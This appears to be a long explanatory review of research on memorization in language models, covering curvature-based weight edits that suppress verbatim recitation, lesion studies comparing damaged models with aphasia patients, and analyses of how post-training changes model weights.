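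Measuring curvature exactly is impractical in a large model. A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights, and a table showing how every pair of them jointly affects the error would have nearly two quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller tables. They applied it to the MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, as follows:

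1. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text. For each weight matrix, they recorded the incoming signals, a, and the error gradients at its outputs, g.
2. They averaged the products of every pair of incoming signals to get a table A, and those of every pair of gradients to get a table G. These are the activation and gradient covariances.
3. They approximated the curvature as F ≈ G ⊗ A, where ⊗ means multiplying every entry of G by every entry of A.
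4. They split A into input patterns and G into output patterns (their eigenvectors), each with a number for its average strength (its eigenvalue). Each pairing of an input pattern with an output pattern is one component of the weight matrix, and its curvature is the product of the two strengths.
5. They ranked the components by these products, kept the highest until they made up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

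Suppose a matrix has two input patterns, with strengths 5 and 1, and two output patterns, with strengths 8 and 2. Multiplying each input strength by each output strength gives 40, 10, 8 and 2, which add up to 60. To keep 60% of the curvature, the researchers need components totaling at least 36, so they keep the one with 40 and delete the other three.

K-FAC's approximation can be wrong. For a single weight, the curvature is the average of a²g², which K-FAC replaces with the product of the averages of a² and g². If a is 1 in half of the examples, g is 1 in the other half, and both are otherwise zero, the true average is zero but the estimate is ½ × ½ = 0.25. Bernstein and colleagues found a separation without this approximation, so the general idea doesn't depend on it.

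Merullo and colleagues edited three of the 32 layers in OLMo-2 7B. In the MLPs of layers 23, 24 and 25, they edited two of the three weight matrices and kept 60% of the curvature in each. They calculated the curvature without needing examples of memorized text, but used about 500 memorized passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to delete.

### What the edit removed

The team tested the edited model on about 500 more passages from its training corpus, giving it 64 tokens and checking the next 48. They also tested it on 512 famous quotations, asking the model to supply the last eight tokens of each.

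For comparison, they used BalancedSubnet, which Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues developed in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) to remove chosen passages. It learns which weights to set to zero so that the error rises on those passages but stays low on other text. Neither method's passages included the quotations.

| OLMo-2 7B | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
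| Exact recitation of corpus passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Exact recitation of famous quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 |
| Mixed reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard) | 49.9% | 47.5% | 46.3% |
| Trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |

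A perplexity of 19 means the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely ones. The curvature edit raised perplexity by 20%, a real loss in predictive ability but much smaller than the loss of recitation. Only 8.8% of the corpus continuations were at least three-quarters correct, so few of the failures were near misses.

The edit may have disrupted the quotations more than the corpus passages, even though the quotations had a higher success rate. They succeeded 16.1% of the time over eight tokens, compared with 3.4% over 48 tokens for the passages. If the chance of a first mistake were the same at every token, those rates would mean getting about 80% of tokens right in the quotations and about 93% in the passages.

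The result also doesn't depend on curvature in particular. Merullo and colleagues tried a simpler edit that ignores the data and removes the components of the weight matrices with the smallest singular values. In the 7-billion-weight model this did about as well, with 3.0% of corpus passages and 17.5% of quotations surviving at a perplexity of 22.5. In a 1-billion-weight model, the curvature edit was clearly better on quotations, with 27.7% surviving compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit. Recitation in these models seems to depend on many weak components that ordinary text needs less, and curvature is one of several ways to find them.

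### Arithmetic and facts

The components that the edit removed are also used for tasks other than recitation. Across a range of tests, the edited model's scores were 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, but only 74–86% on factual questions it had to answer from memory and 66–74% on arithmetic.

In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its score on an object-counting test fell from 62.4% to 39.6%, while its score on true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

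Merullo and colleagues suggest that models may memorize arithmetic, or that precise calculation may need components that are used for little else. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, where they work, points out that people also rely on memorized multiplication tables for mental arithmetic. But a component can be specialized without storing memorized answers. A circuit that adds numbers correctly would also have low average curvature if most text contained no addition.

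BalancedSubnet's results suggest that removing recitation doesn't have to do much damage to factual recall and arithmetic. It stopped the model from reciting nearly as many corpus passages as the curvature edit did, and lowered its scores by only 1.4 points on trivia and 6.5 on maths. But it left 60% of the quotations intact, so it seems to have found weights that matter for passages like those in its training set, rather than anything common to all memorized text. The curvature edit removes more memorized text but also harms more abilities, and Goodfire concedes that it can be heavy-handed.

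### Common phrases may survive the edit

The averaging argument predicts that common material will survive better than rare material. If one passage appears 100 times as often as another and is otherwise the same, the average curvature along its direction is 100 times as high.

Merullo and colleagues found this pattern for facts. They tested 26 factual relations and ordered them by how often each pair of names appears together in text. Accuracy on the most common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. On the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, it fell by 78% of its original value. The ordering is approximate because it came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data and reflects how that model represents each relation as well as frequency.

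Tests on a few well-known phrases gave mixed results. The edited 7-billion-weight model could still continue "We the People of the United States" and "The quick brown fox jumps", but after "Double, double toil and trouble" it repeated "toil and trouble" instead of going on to the fire and the cauldron. The tests used 11 hand-picked prompts, and a model could complete some of them, such as "The opposite of up is", without having memorized a phrase.

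A phrase's curvature depends on how predictable it is as well as how often it occurs. If only two next tokens are plausible and the model gives one of them probability p, the curvature with respect to the gap between their scores is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.01 when p is 99%. Each occurrence of text that a model predicts with near certainty therefore adds little curvature. A greeting like "how are you" could rank high in curvature because it occurs so often, or low because its last word is so predictable.

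Most of the text Merullo and colleagues removed is also unlike the speech that survives in aphasia. Their randomly chosen examples include web-page boilerplate, lists of numbers and a contact address. The quotations are closer to such speech, and the loss of most of them is the best evidence that the edit affects well-known wording too. But this loss doesn't show that counting, prayers or greetings rely on the components the edit deleted.

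### Blocked passages and erased passages

An edit can stop a recitation without destroying what the model has stored. After the curvature edit, OLMo-2 7B's sentence about the Dursleys included "Privet Drive, London, were proud to say that they". The added word "London" would make the output fail an exact-match test, but the model clearly still had the rest of the sentence stored.

After BalancedSubnet, the model often repeated the word "measure" when given the start of a memorized passage, but it continued many other prompts normally. A model that had simply lost the passage would not respond to it so differently, so at least part of what lets the model recognize such passages must have survived.

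Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased any memories completely. When they shifted the prompt's position in a passage, the average exact match roughly doubled, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after the curvature edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 after BalancedSubnet. These matches are still far shorter than the original recitations, so the edits did more than break the link to one particular prompt.

In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) made much smaller edits to an older OLMo model, also with 7 billion weights. They took 634 passages of 20 tokens that the model could reproduce at least approximately. For each passage, they chose a few MLP neurons that raised the score of a memorized token and changed the neurons' output weights to lower that score instead. With at most five such changes per passage, the model still reproduced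 24% of the passages in at least one of 21 attempts using different ways of picking tokens.

These edits added a signal against the memorized token and left most of the other weights alone. In one example, switching off a neuron completely did not stop the model from continuing the first line of *Pride and Prejudice*, but changing the neuron's output did. The model evidently didn't need the neuron to produce the line, even though the neuron could block it. A small edit that stops a recitation is therefore poor evidence that the edited weights stored the passage.

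Random changes to a model's weights can even bring a passage back. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, looked for passages that a Pythia model could not recite at one point in training but produced almost exactly later, apparently without having seen them again. They added a little random noise to every weight in the earlier copy of the model and kept the best of 200 tries. This recovered many of those passages but not passages the model had yet to see, so luck alone can't explain the result.

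Duan and colleagues searched for repeats of at least 30 matching tokens, so they could have missed near-duplicates. One of their examples is an automatic help message from a chat room, and the model probably saw several versions of it. But the noise contained no information about the passages, so the earlier copy of the model must have stored much of their wording even though it couldn't recite them.

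### Switching off attention

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, left the MLP layers alone and instead bypassed attention in one layer at a time, so that each position in the text used only its own information in that layer and none from earlier positions. They tested GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion weights.

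Bypassing attention in one of the early layers usually left the models reciting almost nothing, scoring no better than chance on other tests and writing incoherent text. The same intervention in the last quarter of the layers greatly reduced recitation but hardly affected most test scores.

Bypassing a single late layer had less effect on recitation in the larger models. Bypassing a quarter of the layers brought exact recitation close to zero in every model, and bypassing the last quarter did the least damage to other abilities.

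Menta and colleagues conclude that late attention layers are mainly responsible for memorization. A simpler explanation is that changing a late layer has a small effect on the output. The effect of an early change can grow as it passes through every later layer, as their mathematical analysis suggests, while a late change has few layers left to amplify it. A late change may be just large enough to alter one token in 32 or 50, and a single altered token fails an exact recitation test.

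How well other abilities seem to survive also depends on which tests are used. The reasoning tests with the smallest drops in score were multiple-choice, so the model only had to rank the right answer above the others. Scores fell further on tests of language understanding, one of which requires the exact last word of a long passage. That test is more like recitation because a small change in the probabilities the model assigns to words can make its answer wrong.

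*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* more carefully separates a loss of recitation from general damage. It describes a program that learned which attention heads could be removed from a model without making it worse at predicting Wikipedia articles. The program's goal did not involve memorized text. Removing 374 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-6.9B cut the number of passages it could recite from 20,000 to 3,500, while its perplexity on Wikipedia improved slightly, from 6.90 to 6.73.

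Removing the same number of heads at random also reduced recitation, to 4,751 passages, but perplexity rose to 17.20. General damage can therefore stop recitation, but it isn't necessary. (For GPT-2-XL, the study lists identical recitation counts after the random removal of 729 heads and of 558, which looks like a reporting error, so the Pythia results are a better guide.)

The team also measured the gap between the scores of the model's two most likely tokens. Without the heads, Pythia-2.8B's average gap on memorized text fell from 8.79 to 3.60, which lowers the odds of the top token over the second from about 6,600 to 1 to about 37 to 1. On other text, the gap fell only from 2.01 to 1.86. The heads had apparently made the model much more confident when reciting.

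Pruning may have harmed other abilities more than the results show, since the study reports each pruned model's performance only on the benchmark that guided the pruning. A model that improved on Wikipedia text could have become worse at other things, and the team did not test factual recall. When they used the last-word test to guide the pruning instead, the program chose a different set of heads, and recitation again fell sharply. Recitation therefore seems to depend on many heads rather than one small group.

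### Half of a double dissociation

These experiments stop a model from reciting but leave most of its ability to generate text. Aphasia usually has the reverse effect. The closest human parallel is the man who could converse in two languages but could no longer recite his prayers. On their own, the experiments can provide only half of a double dissociation.

Another objection to these experiments is that damage removes the harder task first, and recitation may be the harder task because the test demands an exact match. This doesn't easily explain the head-pruning results, where recitation collapsed but ordinary prediction got no worse on the text measured. The objection is harder to rule out for the curvature edit, which also made ordinary prediction worse.

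Researchers could also test whether recitation survives without the other abilities by reversing the curvature method, deleting the high-curvature components and keeping the low ones. Merullo and colleagues' measurements suggest that this would probably stop recitation too. In layer 22, the top tenth of the input patterns responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text than to memorized text, so memorized text still activated them about four-fifths as strongly as ordinary text did. The bottom half responded 23% more strongly to memorized text. A component's activity doesn't prove that recitation needs it, but these differences are much too small to suggest two separate routes.

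Even a model that stores memorized text separately might not pass this test. Ghosal and colleagues trained models with neurons reserved for each repeated sequence, but those neurons always worked together with the ones shared across all text. Removing the shared neurons would probably stop recitation too, because the reserved ones were never trained to work without them.

The result closest to the aphasic pattern in these studies came from a control experiment. With 374 randomly chosen attention heads removed, Pythia-6.9B had two and a half times its normal perplexity but still recited almost a quarter of the 20,000 passages. Perplexity alone can't show whether the model could still write a sensible sentence.

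## Damaged language models compared with patients

A model with the aphasic pattern would fail to write a simple new sentence but could still recite a nursery rhyme. When Menta and colleagues bypassed attention in one early layer, their models usually lost both abilities.

Other groups have damaged models specifically to compare them with patients. They disagree about how closely the two resemble each other. They mostly tested storytelling, comprehension and naming, and almost no rote speech.

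### A test for text-only models

Standard aphasia tests ask patients to name objects and repeat spoken words, which a text-only model can't do. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2025) adapts one of these tests for text. The adapted version has five open requests, such as "Tell me about your first job", ten short comprehension questions, and five words or sentences to repeat exactly. Raters check the answers to the open requests for 19 symptoms, including invented words, missing function words and drifting off topic.

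One symptom, "stereotypies and automatisms", is close to Jackson's automatic speech. It covers overlearned phrases that a speaker repeats with ease, such as "Dammit, dammit, dammit". But in the battery, such phrases count only as a fault. It has no task that involves counting or reciting a prayer or proverb, so it can't show that someone can still produce them.

The sentences to repeat include a familiar one, "The sun rises in the East", and a new one, "The ambitious journalist discovered where we'd be going". These are almost a matched pair, but the new sentence is longer, and a model can copy both from the prompt without having memorized either.

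The symptom ratings are also rough. When more than one speech-language pathologist rated the same text, their agreement was 0.286 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts' majority view about as well, at 0.255.

### 112,426 answers from damaged models

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) used the battery on five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about a billion weights. For each lesion, they picked one weight matrix in one layer and set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its weights to zero. This gave 2,528 lesions and 112,426 answers. Gemini scored the answers, along with 6,000 samples of human speech from AphasiaBank, a research archive. Five-sixths of the speech samples came from people with aphasia and the rest from people without it.

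The models showed every kind of symptom, but in very different proportions from people. The team compared people's spoken stories with the models' answers to open requests, and the table gives the average frequency of the symptoms in each category.

| Kind of symptom | Speakers in AphasiaBank | Damaged models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning and word choice | 18.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 17.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
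| Fluency | 15.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Speech sounds (judged from spelling) | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Repetition, stock phrases and drifting off topic | 14.2% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

Roll and colleagues conclude that the symptoms of aphasia depend on how the human brain is organized and don't follow from the structure of language itself. The last column weakens this argument, because the intact models had almost the same profile as the damaged ones. Much of the difference between the models and people must therefore come from greedy decoding, which tends to make small models repeat themselves. Damage in roughly the last 30% of the layers also had almost no effect, and including these lesions in the average hides the effects of the more harmful ones.

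A separate comparison supports their conclusion better. Speech-language pathologists rated 306 human texts and 255 texts from damaged models, mostly older ones such as GPT-2 and Pythia. Fifty of the human texts fit a classical type of aphasia, but none of the models' texts did.

The team also compared types of aphasia with types of lesion. The closest match was between anomic aphasia and damage to one of the matrices that determine which earlier words an attention head uses, with a similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical patterns. But the speech of people without aphasia also matched damage to that matrix most closely, at 0.70, so the match isn't specific to aphasia.

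To check whether the location of the damage mattered, the team zeroed this matrix in the first 13 layers of a Gemma model. The model's answers shrank to about a tenth of normal length, whereas zeroing the same number of weights at random left the length unchanged. However, scorers using the full list of symptoms found at least one symptom in 80% of answers after the targeted lesion and 83% after the random lesions. Location therefore affected how the model failed more than how often it showed a symptom.

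None of the 20 prompts tested rote speech, but some damaged models produced stock phrases anyway. Stereotypies were about one percentage point more common after damage to MLP layers than after damage to attention, but the difference was not significant once the team corrected for testing 21 symptoms. Many of these phrases were unlike a patient's greetings or oaths. For example, one model kept repeating "I was a little bit of a", which is not a familiar expression.

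In another example, which is closer to a real formula, a Gemma model with damaged attention started to describe a boy pushing a girl, then wrote "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request". Models usually learn such phrases in post-training, so if the phrase outlasts the ability to describe a scene, the surviving formula may come from alignment training rather than pretraining. The response may also have been an ordinary refusal to describe violence, and one example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

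For the Llama and OLMo families, the team tested a base model and a version with instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned versions had 81% fewer symptoms, but the symptoms occurred in similar proportions (the average correlation was 0.857). This would fit the idea that post-training doesn't change a model's basic organization. But Roll and colleagues warned when they introduced the battery that a base model may do badly on it because it hasn't learned to follow instructions. The 81% difference therefore doesn't show that post-training protects a model from damage.

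### Lesions based on patients' speech

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a closer resemblance in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They studied an ordinary OLMo model and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of OLMoE has 64 small networks, called experts, in place of a single MLP, and a router sends each token to 8 of them. Much of the same team published a study of expert lesions in 2025.

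They chose the lesions in three steps:

1. They trained one copy of each model on 313 speech samples from people with Broca's aphasia, and another on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense.
2. They ranked the model's components by a measure that multiplies each weight by its gradient and adds up the results over training.
3. They returned to the original model and overwrote up to the top 2% of components with random weights. In OLMoE, that is about 20 of 1,024 experts.

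The team then gave the models the text-compatible parts of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test scored out of 100. A score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. Intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so losing about one point was enough to put them in the aphasic range. Larger lesions lowered the score further, and targeted lesions lowered it more than random lesions of the same size.

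The random lesions control for the amount of damage but not for the importance of the damaged components. Patients' speech is still English, so the components ranked highest by training on it may be those that matter most for English in general. A better control would rank components by training on healthy people's speech and then damage the same number of top-ranked components. The overall score also measures severity, so a drop in it can't show which type of aphasia a model has.

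The study gives one example of how damage affects a stock phrase. When the team asked "How are you today?", the intact model replied "I am fine, thank you", and models with random lesions also replied normally. A lesion meant to mimic Broca's aphasia reduced OLMoE's reply to "Yes", and the other targeted lesions produced repetitive or irrelevant replies. Patients with severe aphasia often keep social formulas like this one, so the comparison with aphasia would predict the opposite result. But this is only one exchange, and the team did not pair it with a new sentence of similar difficulty. The published scores combine all the test items, so they can't be used to compare rote with new material.

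Yang and colleagues' picture-naming study, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, also reports a resemblance to patients. It found that damage to the early layers stopped the model from answering, damage to the middle layers produced words with the wrong meaning, and damage to the late layers produced invented words. This match is more detailed than an overall score could show. But picture naming is only the propositional half of Lum and Ellis's matched pairs. The study didn't test the same words after a familiar cue, so it can't show whether rote speech survives.

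### Aphasic or just scrambled

A damaged model can resemble a patient on some measures while producing text that no patient would. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes a classifier that sorts text into normal speech, several kinds of aphasia, and "model scrambles" such as endless loops and stray brackets. The paper uses it to check a 2025 method by Chengcheng Wang and colleagues that matches damaged models to patients by the similarity of their text. Of 47 answers from these damaged models, the classifier labelled 35 as scrambles, 8 as normal and 4 as aphasic.

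The team's own method disables attention heads until the classifier assigns the desired type of aphasia a probability above 50%. The team tested it on 11 models with two tasks, retelling Cinderella and explaining how to make a sandwich. The method reached that threshold in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia, and the other 12 produced scrambled text. Human experts agreed with 90% of the classifier's labels for the damaged models' answers.

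However, a program that searches thousands of lesions for ones that produce an aphasic answer will probably find some by chance, a risk that Juola and Plunkett's results suggest. The team tested for this by giving the damaged models other prompts, since a person with Broca's aphasia has it whatever they are talking about. The lesions aimed at Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. They had caused general damage instead. Across all 54 successful lesions, the median score on 15 short comprehension and repetition questions was 4, compared with 8.5 when the same models were intact.

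Disabling the heads also did most of its harm while the model read the request. When the team restored the heads' normal signals during reading and disabled them only during writing, 53 of the 54 lesions no longer produced the target. People with Broca's aphasia have nearly the reverse problem, since they understand speech relatively well but struggle to produce it. Damage to reading is likely to stop recitation, because a model has to identify a passage from its opening words.

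The team also tried steering, which leaves every component working but adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals. The pattern was the average difference between those signals when the model processed transcripts from patients and when it processed transcripts from healthy speakers. Steering carried over to new prompts much better than the lesions did. Among answers that weren't scrambled, at least one of two experts recognized the intended type of aphasia in 65% of those steered toward Broca's and 63% of those steered toward Wernicke's.

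The experts identified 77 steered answers as scrambled. The analysis covered 272 answers, but 77 out of 272 is not a meaningful rate because the experts could choose only between "aphasic" and "not aphasic" for some of them. Steering is also weak evidence about which abilities damage can separate, because an intact model that writes like a patient may be imitating the patient's style without having lost any ability.

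The team did not test counting or verse. One of their examples looks like the aphasic pattern, because a routine reply survived while storytelling did not, but it is weak evidence. With 101 heads disabled, Llama-2-13B-chat's entire version of Cinderella was "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", yet when the team asked whether it knew the story, it began "Yes, I am familiar with the story". Saying yes is much easier than telling a story, and the search rejected any lesion that made this model deny knowing the story, so the "yes" was a condition for including the example.

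The method could even have hidden surviving formulas. When collecting scrambled text to train the classifier, the team gave instructions to count stock apologies and refusals as machine failures, which makes sense for a study of human-like aphasia. But a chat model that had lost everything except its refusal phrases might be the closest equivalent to a patient who can say only "goodbye", and this classifier would probably label its output as scrambled.

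### Limits of the comparison with brains

The dual-process account attributes formulaic speech to brain regions that a left-hemisphere stroke can leave intact. A language model has no second hemisphere, basal ganglia or separate system for movement, and all its text passes through the same stack of layers. It might still develop separate components for rote text within those layers, but the human evidence gives no particular reason to expect them. If models don't show the aphasic pattern, that wouldn't be evidence against the dual-process account in people either.

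Patients' brains may also reorganize after a stroke, and Duh and colleagues' participants were at least a year past theirs. A damaged model doesn't change unless someone trains it again. Setting weights to zero also sends later layers signals unlike those they normally receive. Roll and colleagues partly addressed this problem by replacing weights with their average value instead, and got similar results.

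Post-training is even less like a stroke, because it makes many small changes to a working model and keeps adjusting them toward better answers, so it can improve the model's ability to compose text. If a lesion destroyed composition but spared recitation, that would suggest that recitation doesn't need the damaged components. It wouldn't show that post-training leaves the components used for recitation unchanged, since training can update any weight that affects the model's output on the training examples.

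Steering may be a closer parallel to alignment training, because both change how a working model behaves. But steering doesn't change the weights, so it can't show which weights training would alter.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would damage a base model and its post-trained version in the same way, then compare rote and new text in both. Researchers would first need to match the two kinds of text for difficulty. As in Lum and Ellis's pairs, the same word can follow a familiar cue or a new one. For example, "lamb" completes both "Mary had a little" and "The ewe was nursing her newborn". Researchers would keep only pairs in which the intact model gives the word about the same probability after both cues. Otherwise, the rote version might survive the damage only because it was easier.

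The tasks would need to involve more than single words, because a damaged model might manage one word but not a sentence. The rote task could be to continue a prayer or nursery rhyme. The new task could be to put an unfamiliar sentence into the past tense, which also has a single correct answer. Both models would need worked examples in the prompt, because the base model might otherwise fail for lack of instruction training. Scoring each token separately, with the correct earlier tokens supplied, would prevent one mistake from lowering the scores of later tokens.

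The second task is to avoid choosing lesions because they give the desired result. Researchers could apply thousands of random lesions of different sizes, in different layers and components, and plot the rote score against the new-text score for each. If both abilities draw on a single capacity, the points should lie on one rising curve, apart from noise. But suppose lesion A leaves 90% of rote answers and 40% of new ones correct, while lesion B leaves 60% and 70%. From A to B, one ability falls and the other rises, which a single capacity can't explain. Researchers could search for such pairs using half of the test items, then use the other half to check that the difference holds.

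Comparing the base model with the post-trained version would test the second half of the original claim. If post-training leaves a separate rote route unchanged, the same lesions should harm recitation by about the same amount in both versions. If post-training adds a gate that blocks recitation, some lesions might damage the gate and so improve recitation in the post-trained version. To detect this, the test would need passages that the model has learned not to reproduce, as well as prayers and rhymes that it has not been trained to withhold.

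Much of what this would require already exists. Roll and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of two models and ran their main experiments on a laptop. Small models may have memorized too few long passages, but larger ones would need heavier damage to show symptoms. In a model with 7 billion weights, the team detected no symptoms after disabling parts of a single layer.

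## What post-training changes inside a model

With open models, researchers can study how post-training changes the parts used for recitation by subtracting the weights before post-training from the weights after it, or by running the same circuit experiment on both versions. These methods are more direct than damaging a model, which can't show what post-training does to those parts.

### How many weights change

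Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, did the subtraction for a range of published models. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15%. (The team counts preference training as a form of reinforcement learning.)

Even a method that changes as little as 4% of the weights could affect how a model produces a particular passage, because nearly every weight matrix in every layer had a similar share of the changed weights. The exception was the normalization layers, which rescale signals and hardly changed. If training changes 20% of the weights at random, about 800 of a neuron's 4,000 incoming weights will change, so almost every neuron could respond slightly differently.

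The updates were also nearly full-rank, averaging more than 99% of the maximum rank. Rank measures how many independent patterns of input an update affects, and a sparse update can affect more of them than a dense one. Suppose a matrix has four inputs and four outputs, and training adds 0.1 to the four weights on its diagonal. Only a quarter of the weights change, but the output changes for every input except all zeros, so the update has full rank. If training instead adds 0.1 to all 16 weights, each output changes by 0.1 times the sum of the inputs. Inputs that sum to zero give the same output as before, and the rank is only one.

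Rank doesn't measure how strong each direction is, so a nearly full-rank update could still act mainly along a few directions. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that one direction in each reinforcement learning update was much stronger than any other and acted like a switch for reasoning. The many weaker directions together still made up most of the update.

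The text a model trains on seems to matter more than the training method. In Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison, updates were sparse when the text resembled what the model would already write, and dense when it didn't:

| Model | Training | Text | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Supervised | The model's own selected answers | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference | Similar to its earlier fine-tuning | 81.4% |
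| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | Unlike the model's own | 6.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | Preference | Unlike the model's own | 7.7% |

A model already gives text like its own a high probability, so training on that text leaves little error to correct. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning overlap in the share of weights they leave unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left 60% of one model's weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left only 47% of another's.

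If this pattern holds for alignment training, the first supervised fine-tuning on refusals probably changes most of a model's weights, because a base model rarely writes anything like a refusal. Most released models have had this kind of fine-tuning, so it is very unlikely that all the weights they use for recitation kept exactly the same values. A useful version of the claim has to be about how large the changes are and what they affect.

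### How rounding hides small changes

Rounding explains much of the sparsity. Many models store their weights in a 16-bit format, bfloat16, in which the values near a weight w are about |w|/128 apart. Rounding to the nearest value erases any change smaller than half that gap. Near 0.02, for example, the gap is about 0.00012, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. Reinforcement learning often moves a weight by only about 0.000001 per step, so changing the stored value would take around 60 steps in the same direction.

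Training programs usually keep a more precise copy of the weights, where these small steps accumulate. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that only 0.4–0.5% of the rounded weights in a Qwen model changed at each step, while the precise copy kept changing. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that the share of weights that change depends mainly on the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. In that study, reinforcement learning became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, so developers have a good reason to keep the steps small, even though rounding then hides most of them.

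When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate in *The Path Not Taken*, the sparsity of the weight changes largely disappeared. They still don't think rounding fully explains the sparsity. The more precise copy of the weights accumulates steps, so a weight that training keeps pushing in one direction eventually reaches a new stored value. Training must have pushed the weights that look unchanged only weakly or in inconsistent directions.

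The published percentages also depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001, as did Wu and colleagues, while Zhu and colleagues counted any change in the stored value. In DeepCoder-1.5B, 70% of the weights were unchanged under the first rule and 45.5% under the second. Stored values near 0.0005 are about 0.000004 apart, so a weight of that size can move two steps and still count as unchanged under the first rule. The original estimate that reinforcement learning changes 5–30% of weights is therefore probably too low. Zhu and colleagues' figures range from 8% to 64%.

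A weight that rounds to its old value is unchanged in the released model, even if its higher-precision copy changed during training. But this isn't evidence that there was no training pressure to change it.

Tiny weight changes can also have a large effect when there are enough of them. Gao and Gao trained a model on logic puzzles for a single step, at a learning rate that moves each weight by about a millionth. Its accuracy on 64 puzzles rose from 17% to 84% with precise weights, but with rounded weights it was still at 19% after three steps. One step that small can hardly have taught the model logic, so it probably made the model use an ability it already had. So the size of individual weight changes is a poor guide to how much a model's recitation will change.

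### Which directions the updates take

A weight matrix can be split into pairs of input and output patterns, each pair with a strength called its singular value. The strongest pairs are the matrix's principal directions. Zhu and colleagues studied models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and code. This training barely rotated the principal directions, and the weights it changed overlapped with the most important principal weights less than chance would predict. Supervised fine-tuning rotated the principal directions much more. Two preference-trained Llama models showed the same pattern as the reinforcement learning models, which makes the result more relevant to alignment training.

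One proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning keeps each new version of the model close to the last, so training can move furthest in low-curvature directions, where the model's output is least sensitive.

Reinforcement learning may mostly change the low-curvature part of the weights, where Merullo and colleagues found recitation. Updates that avoid a matrix's strongest components must also fall largely on the weaker ones that recitation seems to depend on.

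A limit on average error gives the least protection to text that relies on directions few other passages use. This is a problem for the claim that post-training leaves recitation untouched. In the earlier example, the average curvature was 0.1 along a direction that only one memorized passage used and 5 along a direction that helped with grammar. Suppose training may raise the average error by no more than 0.0005. It can then move the weights by only 0.014 along the grammar direction, but by 0.1 along the passage's direction. Moving them that far along the passage's direction raises the error on the passage itself by 0.5, a thousand times the average rise.

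The limit permits such a move but doesn't cause it. Nothing in maths training pushes on a direction that only a software licence uses, since the neurons involved stay inactive. There are also so many low-curvature directions that an update could easily miss the ones that matter for a given passage. Wu and colleagues found that separate reinforcement learning runs from the same starting model produced nearly perpendicular updates, even when both runs trained on maths.

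That is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that runs from the same model changed many of the same weights. In one layer, the overlap between runs was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. Two runs can change the same weights in unrelated ways. For example, if one run adds 1 to each of two weights, and another adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second, they change exactly the same weights but in perpendicular directions.

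The effect of post-training on a passage may also depend on how often the passage appeared in pretraining. Eichin and colleagues found that pretraining on other text weakened a model's memory of repeated passages but not of rare ones. If post-training has the same effect, repeated passages would be more vulnerable, because post-training rarely includes another copy.

Zhu and colleagues didn't measure curvature directly because it would have taken too much computation. As a substitute, they used principal weights, which are the large weights in a simplified version of each matrix. This makes it hard to rule out rounding as part of the explanation. A change of 0.00005 can alter a weight of 0.005 but is lost to rounding in a weight of 0.05, and principal weights tend to be large in the full matrix too. Reinforcement learning could therefore appear to avoid principal weights even if it pushed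 all weights equally.

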